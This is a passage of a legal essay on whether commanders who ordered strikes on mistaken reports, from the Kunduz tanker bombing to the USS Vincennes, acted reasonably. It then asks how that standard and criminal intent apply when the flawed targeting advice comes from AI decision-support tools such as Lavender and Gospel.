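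The appeal judges upheld his acquittal. According to the ICTY's *Summary of the Appeals Judgement* (2010), they accepted that the notifications should normally have led to a proper investigation. The failure lay with judicial authorities outside his ministry, and nothing showed that he knew the police were not doing their normal work. The judges added that a report would not be enough if the superior knew that the authorities were not functioning or that the inquiry would be a sham. SENSE, a news agency that covered the tribunal, reported that Judge Liu agreed with the result but found it "acutely troubling" that a superior can effectively do nothing and still escape conviction.

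Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician, sent his militia into the Central African Republic in 2002, where its members murdered, raped and looted. Trial judges at the International Criminal Court convicted him in 2016 of failing to prevent or punish the crimes. The Appeals Chamber acquitted him in June 2018 by three votes to two. Bemba had set up inquiries and said he had written to the country's prime minister about the allegations. The trial judges thought his measures inadequate and partly intended to protect his reputation. The appeal majority held that a commander need not take every measure a court can think of afterwards. It found that the trial judges had given Bemba's motives too much weight and had not properly considered how little a distant commander can do in a foreign country.

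The Bemba ruling makes it easier to defend a commander who responded to a warning with an imperfect inquiry, but it does little to help one who made no inquiry. The dissenting judges thought the majority had been too quick to overturn the trial judges' view of the evidence.

### Colonel Klein and the tankers at Kunduz

The fullest judicial record of a commander acting on bad information about a target comes from Germany. On 3 September 2009, Taliban fighters hijacked two fuel tankers near Kunduz, Afghanistan, which then got stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz River. Colonel Georg Klein, who commanded the German base a few kilometres away, feared that insurgents might use the tankers as bombs against it. Shortly before 2 a.m. the next day, two American F-15s dropped two 500-pound bombs on his orders, killing fighters and many villagers who had come to collect fuel. The exact toll is unknown.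 Germany later paid compensation for 91 dead and 11 injured people without accepting liability.

Klein relied on an Afghan informant who spoke by telephone to an intelligence officer at the base. At least seven times that night, the informant said that the people around the tankers were insurgents and that no civilians were there. Klein could also see infrared video from the aircraft, which showed the tankers where the informant had placed them, but the crowd around them appeared only as dots. He had no troops nearby, and a night patrol to the river would have been dangerous. The American pilots suggested flying low over the sandbank first to scatter the people, but he refused. His team had also told the pilots that German troops were in contact with the enemy, which was untrue.

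The German Federal Prosecutor General closed the criminal investigation in April 2010. Under Germany's Code of Crimes against International Law, a disproportionate attack is a crime only if the attacker is certain that it will cause excessive harm, and the prosecutors accepted that Klein had believed there were no civilians at the river. They thought his belief was understandable because the informant had been consistent and right about the tankers, it was the middle of the night, the nearest villages were some way off, and Klein had no better reconnaissance available. They also rejected a charge under ordinary homicide law because killings in an attack that the law of armed conflict permits are not unlawful.

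The victims' relatives also lost in the civil courts. Abdul Hanan, who lost two young sons, sued the German state with a woman whose husband had died. The Federal Court of Justice dismissed the claims in October 2016 on two grounds. It held that Germany's law on compensation for official misconduct does not apply to the armed forces' combat operations abroad. It also held that Klein had not breached his duty, since he had used the available means of reconnaissance and could not have recognised that civilians were present. The Federal Constitutional Court declined to take the case in 2020. It doubted the first ground, but the claim failed on the second.

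Hanan also complained to the European Court of Human Rights, arguing that Germany had not investigated his sons' deaths effectively. In *Hanan v. Germany* the Grand Chamber found no violation in February 2021. Prosecutors had questioned Klein and the others in his command post and reviewed the video and recorded radio traffic, which the judges considered enough to establish what he had known. The judges saw weaknesses in the first hours, when people from Klein's own command had examined the scene, but did not think these undermined the whole investigation. The court ruled only on the investigation, not on whether the strike or Klein's trust in the informant was justified.

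The seven calls Klein relied on all went to one informant, so they mostly tested whether he was consistent. The video checked him independently, but only on the position of the tankers. Klein had only the informant's word on the decisive question of whether civilians were there. The German courts accepted this because they saw no feasible way of finding out more. That reasoning is weakest on the low pass, which would have taken minutes and given the people at the river a chance to run. The argument for Klein is that the fighters would have run too, possibly with the fuel.

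The German armed forces closed their own disciplinary inquiry into Klein in 2010 without finding a breach of duty, and he later became a brigadier general. In 2011 the majority of a parliamentary committee concluded that the strike had been militarily inappropriate in hindsight, but accepted that he had acted in good faith.

### Two American inquiries that ended without charges

Six years later, on 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired for about half an hour on a hospital in the same city, destroying it and killing at least 42 people. The hospital was a trauma centre run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières. Afghan forces fighting the Taliban in Kunduz had wanted air support against the local headquarters of the Afghan intelligence service, which the Taliban had seized. An American special forces officer on the ground, who could see neither building, authorised the strike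 relying on the Afghans' word.

The investigators from US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, published their findings in April 2016. The crew had taken off early without a full briefing or a list of protected sites, and some of their communications equipment had failed. After evading a missile, the aircraft was further from the city than planned. At that distance, its targeting system directed the crew to an empty field. They then looked for a building that matched the Afghans' description and picked the hospital. When the aircraft moved closer, the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew still relied on the description. About a minute before they fired, they gave the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, where nobody noticed that the site was on the no-strike list. The charity had supplied the hospital's position in advance, and its staff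 telephoned during the attack.

The investigators concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. Central Command did not regard the attack as a war crime, because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Sixteen people, including a general, faced administrative or disciplinary measures such as reprimands and removal from command, but none faced a criminal charge. The warnings in this case were far stronger than any Klein had received, yet the penalties were still at the lower end of those available.

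The drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 led to even less accountability. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members at the city's airport, and intelligence reports warned of another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla. American operators followed such a car for about eight hours and mistook its driver's actions for preparations for an attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation and had been carrying water containers. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

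Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike, called it an honest mistake and found no violation of the law of war. He blamed confirmation bias (the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes) and poor communication between the teams. A child was visible on the video about two minutes before the strike, but Said thought this was easy to miss in real time. Among other changes, he recommended assigning someone in the strike cell to challenge the prevailing view. In December 2021 the defence secretary accepted his commanders' recommendation to punish nobody.

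Everyone who watched the Corolla during those eight hours assumed it was the right one, so each new stop on Ahmadi's route counted against him. The review suggests that observation is not much of a check unless somebody is looking for evidence that the target is innocent. Said's finding fits the American position on honest and reasonable mistakes. Corn (2024), a former US Army lawyer, defends that position in *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability*, but he expects attackers to assess all reasonably available information. Said's conclusion is open to argument on that point, because the video showing the child was available.

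### Misread and mistaken machines

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a radar and weapons system that was then among the most advanced in the world. The Aegis recordings correctly showed an airliner climbing in a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian identification code, but the crew told Captain Will Rogers that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship.

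Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's investigation, traced the F-14 report to an operator who had probably picked up the signal of a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by civilian and military aircraft. A sailor checked the airline timetable but missed the flight. Someone called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers acknowledged it. His ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and it shot down the airliner only seven minutes after take-off. The large displays in front of him did not show altitude, so checking the claim that the aircraft was descending meant reading a smaller screen.

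Fogarty thought that stress had led crew members to fit the data to the attack they expected. He concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and the Navy took no disciplinary action against him. This reasoning matches the Rendulic rule, and it is easier to accept here than it would be for a planned strike because Rogers had little time. But the Navy ran the inquiry itself, and American officials acknowledged only years later that the cruiser had been in Iranian waters. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, without admitting legal liability, to settle Iran's case at the International Court of Justice.

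On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot air defence system near the Kuwaiti border wrongly classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew fired, killing both airmen. British investigators found that the classification criteria were too broad and that the aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed. They also found that the crew had little access to the wider air picture because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. Had they waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it flew on.

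On 2 April Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 after the system reported a ballistic missile, and its pilot died. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the system's operating procedures were largely automatic, that its crews had learned to trust the software, and that they needed more control over it. Neither shootdown led to a criminal trial. The inquiries mostly blamed the people who designed the system, wrote its procedures and trained its users. A junior officer with a minute to decide, no other source of information and instructions to trust the display had little chance of doing better.

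An instruction to trust a machine can excuse the person who follows it, but it can also make the mistake more likely. After the Tornado was shot down, anyone in charge of a Patriot unit had a warning that the software could mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. The F/A-18 shootdown is therefore harder to excuse at the higher levels of command, even if the second crew was no more to blame than the first.

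### What made reliance acceptable

The table sets out the cases in which a decision about a target or an enemy rested on a mistaken report.

| Decision | Source of the mistake | Check | Result for the decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnmark, 1944 | Sparse intelligence on Soviet intentions | Air reconnaissance almost impossible | Acquittal on this charge |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Crew misread accurate data | Timetable search failed; altitude not verified | No disciplinary action |
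| Tornado, 2003 | Patriot software | None available in the time | No criminal trial |
| Kunduz tankers, 2009 | One informant by telephone | Video confirmed the tankers, not who was there | No charges; civil claims failed |
| Kunduz hospital, 2015 | Afghan forces' description and a displaced aim point | Correct aim point and no-strike list disregarded | 16 people disciplined, none prosecuted |
| Kabul, 2021 | Intelligence on a white Corolla | Eight hours of video, read one way | No punishment |

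A source's record mattered, but rarely in a systematic way. Klein's informant had been right about the tankers, which helped persuade the prosecutors. That was weak evidence that the informant was also right about the crowd, however, and none of the inquiries asked how often such sources were wrong. In the High Command case, trust was based on the subordinate's position, with no inquiry into past performance.

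Judges and investigators gave more weight to independent checks, provided the checks concerned the fact in dispute. They were tolerant where no check was feasible, as in Finnmark, and where a commander had looked for one and found it inconclusive. They were least tolerant of the people at Kunduz in 2015, who already had the correct information. Repetition seldom helps, and both the informant's seven calls and the eight hours of surveillance over Kabul strengthened a first impression without testing it.

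Time pressure served as an excuse only when the enemy had imposed it. Rogers and the Patriot crews had minutes or less to decide. The hospital could not move, and the tankers had not moved for several hours. The prosecutors in Klein's case accepted his claim of urgency largely because he feared an attack on the base, and another court might have questioned him harder about it.

Whether the commander knew of warning signs came closest to deciding these cases. The judges in the Hostages and Čelebići cases used such signs to distinguish culpable ignorance from bad luck, and Boškoski would have lost his defence if he had known that the judicial authorities were not working. A warning sign can be a general reason to distrust the source, such as a soldier's drinking or a previous false identification, and need not concern the particular strike.

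Any rule drawn from these cases rests on a small and unusual sample. Mistaken strikes reach a court only if somebody can identify the victims and obtain the evidence, most of which is held by military investigators who work for the armed forces they are examining. Corn points out that pictures of the destruction almost never show what the commander understood or which alternatives were available. Chris Jenks, an American law professor, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* that investigations often fail to establish who was responsible. A decision not to prosecute also does not establish that relying on the source was reasonable. The prosecutors in Klein's case needed only to find that he lacked the knowledge the crime requires. The civil courts did examine his precautions, but they were the courts of his own country. No international tribunal has ruled on a commander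 who attacked civilians because a trusted adviser was wrong.

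## Legal arguments on whether acting on AI advice is reasonable

No court appears to have decided whether a commander was right to trust AI advice about a target, and military doctrine gives little guidance. According to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, neither of Australia's main doctrine publications on targeting and the law of armed conflict settles what standard applies to a soldier who acts on an AI recommendation. Scholars and military lawyers therefore argue from rules written with human advisers in mind, chiefly the duty to verify targets and the reasonable commander standard.

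### Verification starts before the tool proposes anything

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides the use of a targeting tool into stages and argues that the duty to verify applies at every one:

1. The force decides which kinds of people or objects are lawful targets, such as the fighters of an armed group.
2. It chooses a method for recognising them: soldiers on the spot, analysts reading files, or a tool with a human operator.
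3. It chooses the signs by which that method will recognise them.
4. The tool proposes individual targets, and the operator accepts or rejects each one.
5. If the target's whereabouts are unknown, the force finds the person or building and confirms that it has the right one.

Care at one stage cannot make up for carelessness at another. Wolf imagines a force that correctly identifies a factory as military but orders its pilots to attack from too high to tell it apart from similar-looking civilian factories. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the ICTY's prosecutor likewise wrote that a commander must both set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence and direct forces to use the available technical means to identify targets. Software that proposes targets is part of such a system, so checking the software is plausibly part of the duty. Writing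 about Minab on Völkerrechtsblog, Gbele similarly argues that a force that builds AI into targeting must take measures to ensure the AI is accurate and reliable.

Most tools detect signs that tend to go with whatever makes someone a lawful target, rather than detecting it directly. Wolf calls these signs proxy features. A uniform is usually a good proxy, but where fighters wear no uniform, a tool has to combine many weak signs. Press accounts, whose accuracy is disputed, describe Israel's Lavender system as giving almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on signs such as changing phones often or sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant. Changing phones often does not make someone a lawful target and is only weak evidence that they belong to an armed group.

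Someone also has to decide how many signs are enough to treat a person as a fighter. In one of Wolf's examples, 99% of people who show every sign are fighters, but only half of fighters show every sign. Accepting people who show 90% of the signs identifies more fighters, but also mistakes more civilians for fighters. Wolf thinks a commander must put figures on both kinds of error and weigh them, because "feasible" allows for military disadvantages. On this reading, a precaution is feasible if the civilian lives it spares outweigh the harm to the operation. Halving a tool's errors justifies a long delay if the tool is wrong about two targets in ten, but may not if it is wrong about one in a hundred.

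This weighing requires knowing how often the tool is wrong, so Wolf treats finding that out as the first available precaution. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) goes further and argues that a force cannot comply with the law if it fields a system whose behaviour it does not sufficiently understand. That seems too strong, since a force could use a poorly understood tool to decide where to send a drone and then rely entirely on what the drone's operators saw. Human Rights Watch argues more convincingly that a force that deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot then plead lack of time. The inquiries into older mistakes likewise tended to excuse haste only when the enemy had caused it.

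### An analyst and a tool compared

Whether a commander may reasonably rely on an adviser depends partly on what the adviser is like. The table compares a trained intelligence analyst with an AI tool.

| Feature | Human analyst | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Training and certification | Qualification covers a field of work, and the analyst can adapt to new conditions | Testing covers a particular task, version and set of conditions |
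| Track record | Supervisors know it informally, seldom as a figure | Testers can measure it on thousands of known cases, if they have tried |
| Questioning | Can give reasons, admit doubt and go back to the source | May offer only a label or score; a chatbot will answer, but perhaps with an invented justification |
| Personal accountability | Can face discipline or prosecution | None, though its makers and approvers may |
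| Repeated errors | Differ from one analyst to the next | Recur wherever the same conditions do |
| Speed | A team of 25 to 30 might take 200 days to produce 200 targets | Israel's Gospel system reportedly takes 10 |

An AI tool can be tested on a thousand cases, which was impossible with Colonel Klein's informant at Kunduz, so its track record can be far better known than any person's. But that record applies only to the version tested. *Algorithms of war* (Stewart and Hinds, 2023) cites a study in which GPT-4's success rate on a mathematical task fell from 83.6% to 35.2% in three months. A headquarters using a commercial chatbot during such a change might not have noticed it.

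Chris Jenks, in the Lieber Institute's *The AI Ethics Principle of Responsibility and LOAC*, imagines a crewed aircraft and an AI-enabled one under the same commander, each of which mistakes a school for an enemy command post. Investigators can question the pilot and prosecutors can charge him, but they can do neither to the AI system. Jenks asks whether the same mistake could be reasonable for a human and unreasonable for an AI system, and leaves the question open. For the commander, relying on the pilot does seem different from relying on the AI system. Commanders can trust subordinates partly because subordinates risk prison for their own crimes, whereas software cannot be punished. The closest substitute is a named person who tested the tool, approved it for the task and will answer for that decision, and an unvetted tool has no such person.

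A second opinion from the same AI tool is worth less because it may repeat the first one's error. Anna Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, warns in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) that tools which track how people walk or behave may classify disabled civilians as threats, because the training data did not include people who move differently or use walking aids. An analyst can make the same mistake, but if five headquarters use one tool, all five will make it, and their agreement will look like confirmation. However, a single correction to the tool can fix the fault everywhere, which is much harder to do with five teams of analysts. One bad flag should therefore lower a commander's confidence in every similar flag, whereas one bad report from an analyst may be an isolated mistake.

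AI's speed is of limited help in verification. To learn when civilians are present around a building, a force has to watch for as long as they take to come and go, and Stewart and Hinds, who advise the ICRC, point out that this cannot be sped up. Supporters of AI reply that faster work at the earlier stages leaves more time for the final decision. Stewart and Hinds think this oversimplifies targeting, because planners who did not work through the options themselves understand the situation less well when they decide.

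### The case for treating AI output as one more source

Some lawyers think these differences need no new legal test. Under the Galić judgment, an attacker has to make reasonable use of the available information, whether it came from a spy, a satellite or a computer. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) sets out the argument that targeting staffs have used technology for decades, that the commander still decides, and that a decision-support system arguably supplies the results of data analysis much as analysts do. In the paper's account of Gospel, a group including a legal adviser, an intelligence officer and a munitions expert reviews the software's proposals just as it would review proposals from people.

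Israel's defenders rely on the argument that people verify what the AI produces. An article in *JUSTICE*, the journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, says that Israeli procedures confine such systems to gathering intelligence, which people later corroborate and lawyers review. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* similarly describes AI-assisted targeting as a process in which software sorts and ranks and people verify. This argument also makes it harder for commanders to blame the tool. Trabucco and Larsen conclude that an Israeli commander could not escape culpability for civilian deaths by pointing to Gospel's recommendation, because the armed forces must still verify the target and take all feasible precautions.

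Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, reply that such systems do more than assist. Analysing reports from Gaza, they find that the tools help identify, select and nominate targets, which can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. Reviewing a proposal is also different from developing one. If software chose which intercepted calls went into a file, the lawyer reading it sees only the calls that were selected. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, also worry that commanders are handing over part of their thinking to machines. Even Trabucco and Larsen accept that a system can frame a military problem as well as supply facts about it.

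The reply is a good reason to distrust formal review steps, but it does not show that the test is wrong. Judging AI like any other source means asking how often it has been right, on what subject, and who has checked, as a careful officer would with an unfamiliar informant. This position is rather demanding if taken seriously, because the answers may all be unknown for an unvetted tool.

### The case for extra checks

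Others argue that AI advice needs more checking than human advice because nobody can follow the reasoning. Trabucco and Larsen point out that users can neither see how the system reached its conclusion nor confirm that it worked as intended. Stewart and Hinds add that errors accumulate when one program's output feeds the next. Suppose image software mislabels a delivery van as a military vehicle, a second program links the van to a house, and a third ranks the house as a probable weapons store. The commander sees only the ranking. Stewart and Hinds think all information in war needs cross-checking against several sources, but especially AI output, which may sometimes be impossible to verify.

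Human reasoning is often as hard to inspect as an AI tool's. An analyst may work out the explanation for a hunch afterwards, and doctors prescribe some drugs because trials have shown that they work, even though their mechanism is poorly understood. On this view, good test results can replace an explanation. A stricter standard for machines would also have drawbacks. Trabucco and Larsen predict that people will expect more certainty as tools improve. They also predict that some commanders will become too cautious and make their staffs duplicate work, while others will come to trust the tools too much. Jenks suspects that many people already judge AI more severely than humans, but says he does not know why.

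Test results are good grounds for relying on a tool, as long as it is used in conditions like those of the test, but a commander using an unvetted tool has no test results to rely on. The reasons behind a tool's advice are also useful in individual cases, even when its average accuracy is excellent. A tool that is right 95% of the time may be using a ten-year-old map of the building in question, and a commander who could see that would know to doubt the advice without any statistics.

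### The case against refusing a better tool

A commander who avoids AI is not necessarily more careful than one who uses it. *The irresponsibility of not using AI in the military* (Meerveld, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2023) argues that arguments about autonomous weapons have distorted the debate, and that militaries cannot ignore what AI offers for other military decisions. It calls for any assessment to count human weaknesses as well as those of machines. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, makes a moral version of the argument, that leaders who hold back from using AI are not innocent if the result is harm they could have foreseen and avoided.

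Article 57 requires all feasible precautions, and Wolf treats the choice of method as one of them. If an available tool mistakes fewer civilians for fighters than tired analysts do, a commander who prefers the analysts needs a reason. Wolf sees nothing inherent in AI that makes it err more often than people. The ICRC, which is wary of military AI, also accepts that collecting information faster and more widely could help people make decisions that put civilians at less risk.

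The same argument can require the slower human method wherever it makes fewer mistakes. The argument depends entirely on evidence that the tool is better, and that evidence has to account for how many targets the tool proposes. Suppose analysts propose one target a day and get one in five wrong, while a tool proposes twenty a day and gets one in ten wrong. The tool's error rate is half the analysts', but it proposes two mistaken targets a day while they propose one every five days. Its supporters could reply that it also finds far more real targets, which might shorten the war. Still, if the staff can properly check only one target a day, the tool's lower error rate will not protect many civilians.

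It is easier to argue that a commander acted unreasonably by ignoring an AI tool's warning than by ignoring its choice of target. By definition, there is no evidence that an unvetted tool is better at choosing targets, so a commander can hardly be at fault for declining to use it for that. But if the same tool warns that there may be children in a building, ignoring a true warning may lead to their deaths, while acting on a false one would lose the force some time. Commanders already act on warnings from sources they would never trust to nominate a target, and the duty to call off a mistaken attack gives them a legal reason to do so.

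An article on artillery in the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* argues that commanders need not accept every AI recommendation, but that AI changes what people can expect of a commander who acts in good faith. Having the information is no longer enough, because how the commander sorted and prioritised it also matters.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a town has 1,000 buildings, of which 50 are military, and a tool flags 90% of the military buildings and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It would flag 45 military buildings and 95 civilian ones, so only 32% of the flagged buildings would be military. The error rate matters this much because the town has far more civilian buildings than military ones.

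In a briefing, the word "accuracy" can hide how often a tool's flags are wrong. This tool sorts 900 of the 1,000 buildings correctly (45 flagged and 855 left alone), so its maker could truthfully call it 90% accurate. "False positive rate" can also mislead. It can mean the share of civilian buildings that get flagged, which is 10% here, or the share of flags that are wrong, which is 68%. A commander looking at a flagged building needs the second figure. Wolf uses the phrase in both senses.

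Odds make it easier to add further evidence. Before anyone runs the tool, the odds that a given building is military are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. The tool is nine times as likely to flag a military building as a civilian one, so a flag multiplies the odds by nine, to 9 to 19. If a second check has the same error rates and is independent of the tool, a flag from it multiplies the odds by nine again, to 81 to 19. A building flagged by both is military 81% of the time.

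The second check is independent if it is no more likely to be wrong about the buildings the tool got wrong than about the others. The table shows how quickly the benefit of a second check disappears without independence. Some figures include half a building because they are averages.

| Check | Correct flags left | Wrong flags left | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 45 | 95 | 32% |
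| Independent second check | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% |
| Second check that misses half of the tool's mistakes | 40.5 | 47.5 | 46% |
| Second check that approves whatever the tool flagged | 45 | 95 | 32% |

An analyst who looks at the same image with the tool's label already on it is probably closer to the bottom of the table than to the second row, as is a second AI model trained on similar pictures. Wolf distinguishes an operator who asks whether the tool's proposal looks right from one who applies a test that the tool did not use, such as watching who goes in and out. The reported human check on Lavender's proposals was the second kind, since the operator confirmed that the target was a man. But it could catch an error only when the target was a woman, so a male civilian whom the system had wrongly flagged would always pass.

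Of the 50 buildings that pass the independent check, nine or ten are still civilian. Treaty law does not specify whether an 81% chance that a building is military is enough, and the answer probably depends on how much time the force has for further checks. A flag alone, at 32%, is a poor basis for an attack on any reading of the law, but it is useful for deciding where to look because it cuts the search from 1,000 buildings to 140.

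All of this assumes that the commander knows the rates, which is not the case with an unvetted tool. If the tool wrongly flags 1% of civilian buildings, 83% of its flags are correct, but if it wrongly flags 30%, only 14% are. The commander cannot tell from a flag which error rate applies. Good test results from another place would not be enough either, because the share of correct flags also depends on how common military buildings are in the area. With the original error rates, about 90% of flags are correct where half the buildings are military, but only about 4% are correct where five in a thousand are. A confidence score does not help unless somebody has checked that nine in ten buildings with a score of 90 really are military.

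A commander who does not know the tool's error rates is probably legally in doubt, so the Article 52 presumption would protect a flagged house or school until better evidence than the flag rebutted it. The American wording may give a commander more room to rely on the flag, but not much if the commander knew that nobody had tested the tool or could have found out by asking one question.

Staff can estimate how often a tool is wrong even without a formal testing programme. If they run it on 100 local buildings that they know to be civilian and it flags none of them, a rough statistical rule implies that it probably flags fewer than 3% of civilian buildings. If it still finds 90% of the military buildings, at least 61% of its flags in the original town should be correct. The test is crude, and it is useful only if the 100 buildings resemble the rest. But a headquarters with weeks to plan would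 struggle to explain why the test was not feasible.

Trabucco and Larsen recommend telling Danish commanders how developers trained and tested a system and what its risks are, so that the commanders can meet the standard. They also think a commander must stop using a system once reasonable doubt about its reliability arises, even if higher authorities have ordered its use. That duty is harder to carry out with an unvetted tool, because without an expected error rate a commander cannot easily tell a normal number of mistakes from an alarming one.

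### Why proportionality resists calculation

Whether a building is military has a right answer, even if the staff never learn it, but whether the expected civilian harm is excessive is a matter of judgement. Dorsey argues that AI tools threaten to turn this judgement into arithmetic. Lives and military advantage have no common unit, and the number of deaths that would be excessive depends on what destroying the target would achieve that day. A model therefore has to replace the comparison with something countable, such as a score for the target and a ceiling on deaths. These measures leave out important harms, such as families losing their homes and hospitals losing electricity.

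Dorsey sees AI as the latest step in a longer history of putting numbers on war. One of her examples is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which the US military used to set the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed a superior's approval. The value determined who could approve a strike and did not define what was lawful. But an officer whose limit is thirty may easily come to feel that a strike expected to kill twenty needs no further thought. Dorsey worries that AI produces such figures faster and in greater numbers, and that their apparent precision makes them hard to resist.

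One reasonable objection is that staffs estimated civilian casualties long before AI, and a commander who refused to look at an estimate would be less careful for it. Another is that numbers can expose bad judgement. If one commander accepts two civilian deaths to kill a mortar crew and another accepts twenty, a superior can compare the figures and ask why, which is not possible if each commander says only "I weighed everything carefully". Commanders also have wide latitude in these judgements and are not known for consistency, and a first impression can bias them just as a computer's estimate can.

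The objections are strongest for the half of the rule that is a forecast. It asks factual questions about how many people are likely to be in the building and how many the bomb will kill, and investigators can sometimes compare the estimates with what happened. A tool that answers these questions can have a track record, and a commander can ask about it as with any other flag. Nobody can calculate an error rate for "excessive", because there is no agreed list of correct answers to test against. A developer could train a model on past strikes, but its score would measure how well it agrees with earlier commanders, including those who got it wrong. Greipl gives a related warning that users may overlook how far a system's reasoning from probabilities differs from human reasoning, which involves norms.

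Commanders routinely rely on legal advisers, whose opinions have no error rate. But an adviser can explain which facts matter most and what would change the advice, and the commander can argue back. A chatbot can produce similar explanations. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* says that some uncertainty in war, such as what the enemy will do, is irreducible and that users still need human judgement. A tool's output that a strike is "proportionate" is at most a view for the commander to consider. Testing could show that the casualty estimate behind it was sound, but the commander would still have to decide whether that many deaths were too many.

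## Legal arguments on criminal guilt when the bad advice came from software

A commander who believes bad advice can breach the duty to verify a target without committing a crime, because most targeting crimes require intent or knowledge. This can leave a responsibility gap, where serious harm occurs but nobody meets the conditions for being responsible. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, finds this gap both when an algorithm carries out the harmful act and when a human relying on an algorithm does, because no person in either case has the mens rea, the state of mind that the crime requires.

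Most of this literature concerns autonomous weapons. *Introduction*, by Gaeta and Bo, for instance, opens a journal issue that came out of a four-year project on who should answer for war crimes involving such weapons. Lawyers dispute whether the user of an autonomous weapon has carried out the attack at all. That difficulty largely disappears when the software only advises, because a commander who approves a strike on a tool's recommendation has plainly carried it out. The argument is then mostly about the commander's state of mind.

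### The commander who believed the tool

Anyone who approves a criminal strike is a direct perpetrator, so a prosecutor must prove that person's own intent and knowledge. In *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (2023), Antonio Coco, a legal scholar at the University of Essex, gives the example of a drone that misidentifies a civilian car as a military vehicle and an operator who approves the attack. Coco thinks the operator would usually lack the intent to attack civilians, like the commander who mistook a clinic for a barracks. The same reasoning applies to a general who approves a strike on a house from a ranked list.

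Heller (2023), an international lawyer who has advised the International Criminal Court's prosecutor on war crimes, agrees that even a grossly negligent belief of this kind is an excuse. But the belief must be honest, and Coco notes that a court can treat an absurd belief as a sign of lying. A commander would struggle to convince a court that a chatbot had persuaded him a maternity ward was an enemy headquarters if he had visited the ward the week before. The mistake must also negate the intent the crime requires. A commander who wants to kill civilians still has that intent if a faulty tool directs the missile at different civilians.

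For disproportionate attacks, a footnote in the International Criminal Court's Elements of Crimes, which sets out the parts of each offence, requires the accused to have personally judged that the civilian harm would be excessive. Coco argues that someone who trusted the machine too much probably made no such judgement. A commander who approved whatever a tool labelled "proportionate" could therefore be harder to convict than one who judged the harm excessive and attacked anyway, even though this judgement is the part of the decision that commanders have least reason to leave to software.

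One way round this is wilful blindness, where a person realises that a fact is very probably true but avoids confirming it so they can deny knowing it. Suppose a commander notices that a tool's picture of a building is ten years old, suspects that families now live there and tells the staff not to fetch a newer picture. The legal scholar Tim McFarland has proposed treating wilful blindness as knowledge. Coco points out that no International Criminal Court ruling has accepted the idea, and that a wilfully blind commander might still lack the intent to make civilians the object of the attack.

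### Whether running a known risk is enough

Many cases depend on whether recklessness is enough for guilt. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it in the Galić case, following the Red Cross commentary on Additional Protocol I. The International Criminal Court has been stricter. In 2009 its judges held in the Bemba case that the accused must have been almost certain the harm would follow, which rules out dolus eventualis, or foreseeing a possible harm and accepting it. Judges later accepted an attack's indiscriminate nature as evidence of intent, but according to Coco the accused must at least have known that civilians were in the area.

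Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, wants the International Criminal Court to read intent more broadly. The Asser Institute's *New publication autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* (2021) summarises her argument that the present reading does not cover people who knowingly accept that an AI-supported attack may kill civilians. The main argument against her is the wording of Article 30, under which a person must be aware that a consequence "will" occur. The objection that almost every attack in a town carries some risk to civilians is easier to answer, because recklessness covers only unjustified risks. A court could decide whether a risk was justified partly by whether the commander took feasible precautions.

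Bo does not expect a broader reading to close the gap. She argues that even the lower standards would not be met in most cases where people work with machines, because doing so changes what they perceive. An officer who has stopped expecting errors, for example, will not foresee one.

A recklessness standard would cover a commander who had been warned. In *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, Coco (2026) imagines a general who sends an autonomous weapon into a city despite knowing that it has mistaken civilians for fighters. Under pressure for results, the general dismisses the concerns, and the weapon destroys a school. Coco thinks the general could be guilty as a direct perpetrator if recklessness is enough. Under Article 30, the prosecution would probably have to show that the general was practically certain of the result. Heller likewise doubts that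 an operator could plead ignorance after continuing to use a weapon known to have behaved unpredictably, especially if that behavior had violated the law.

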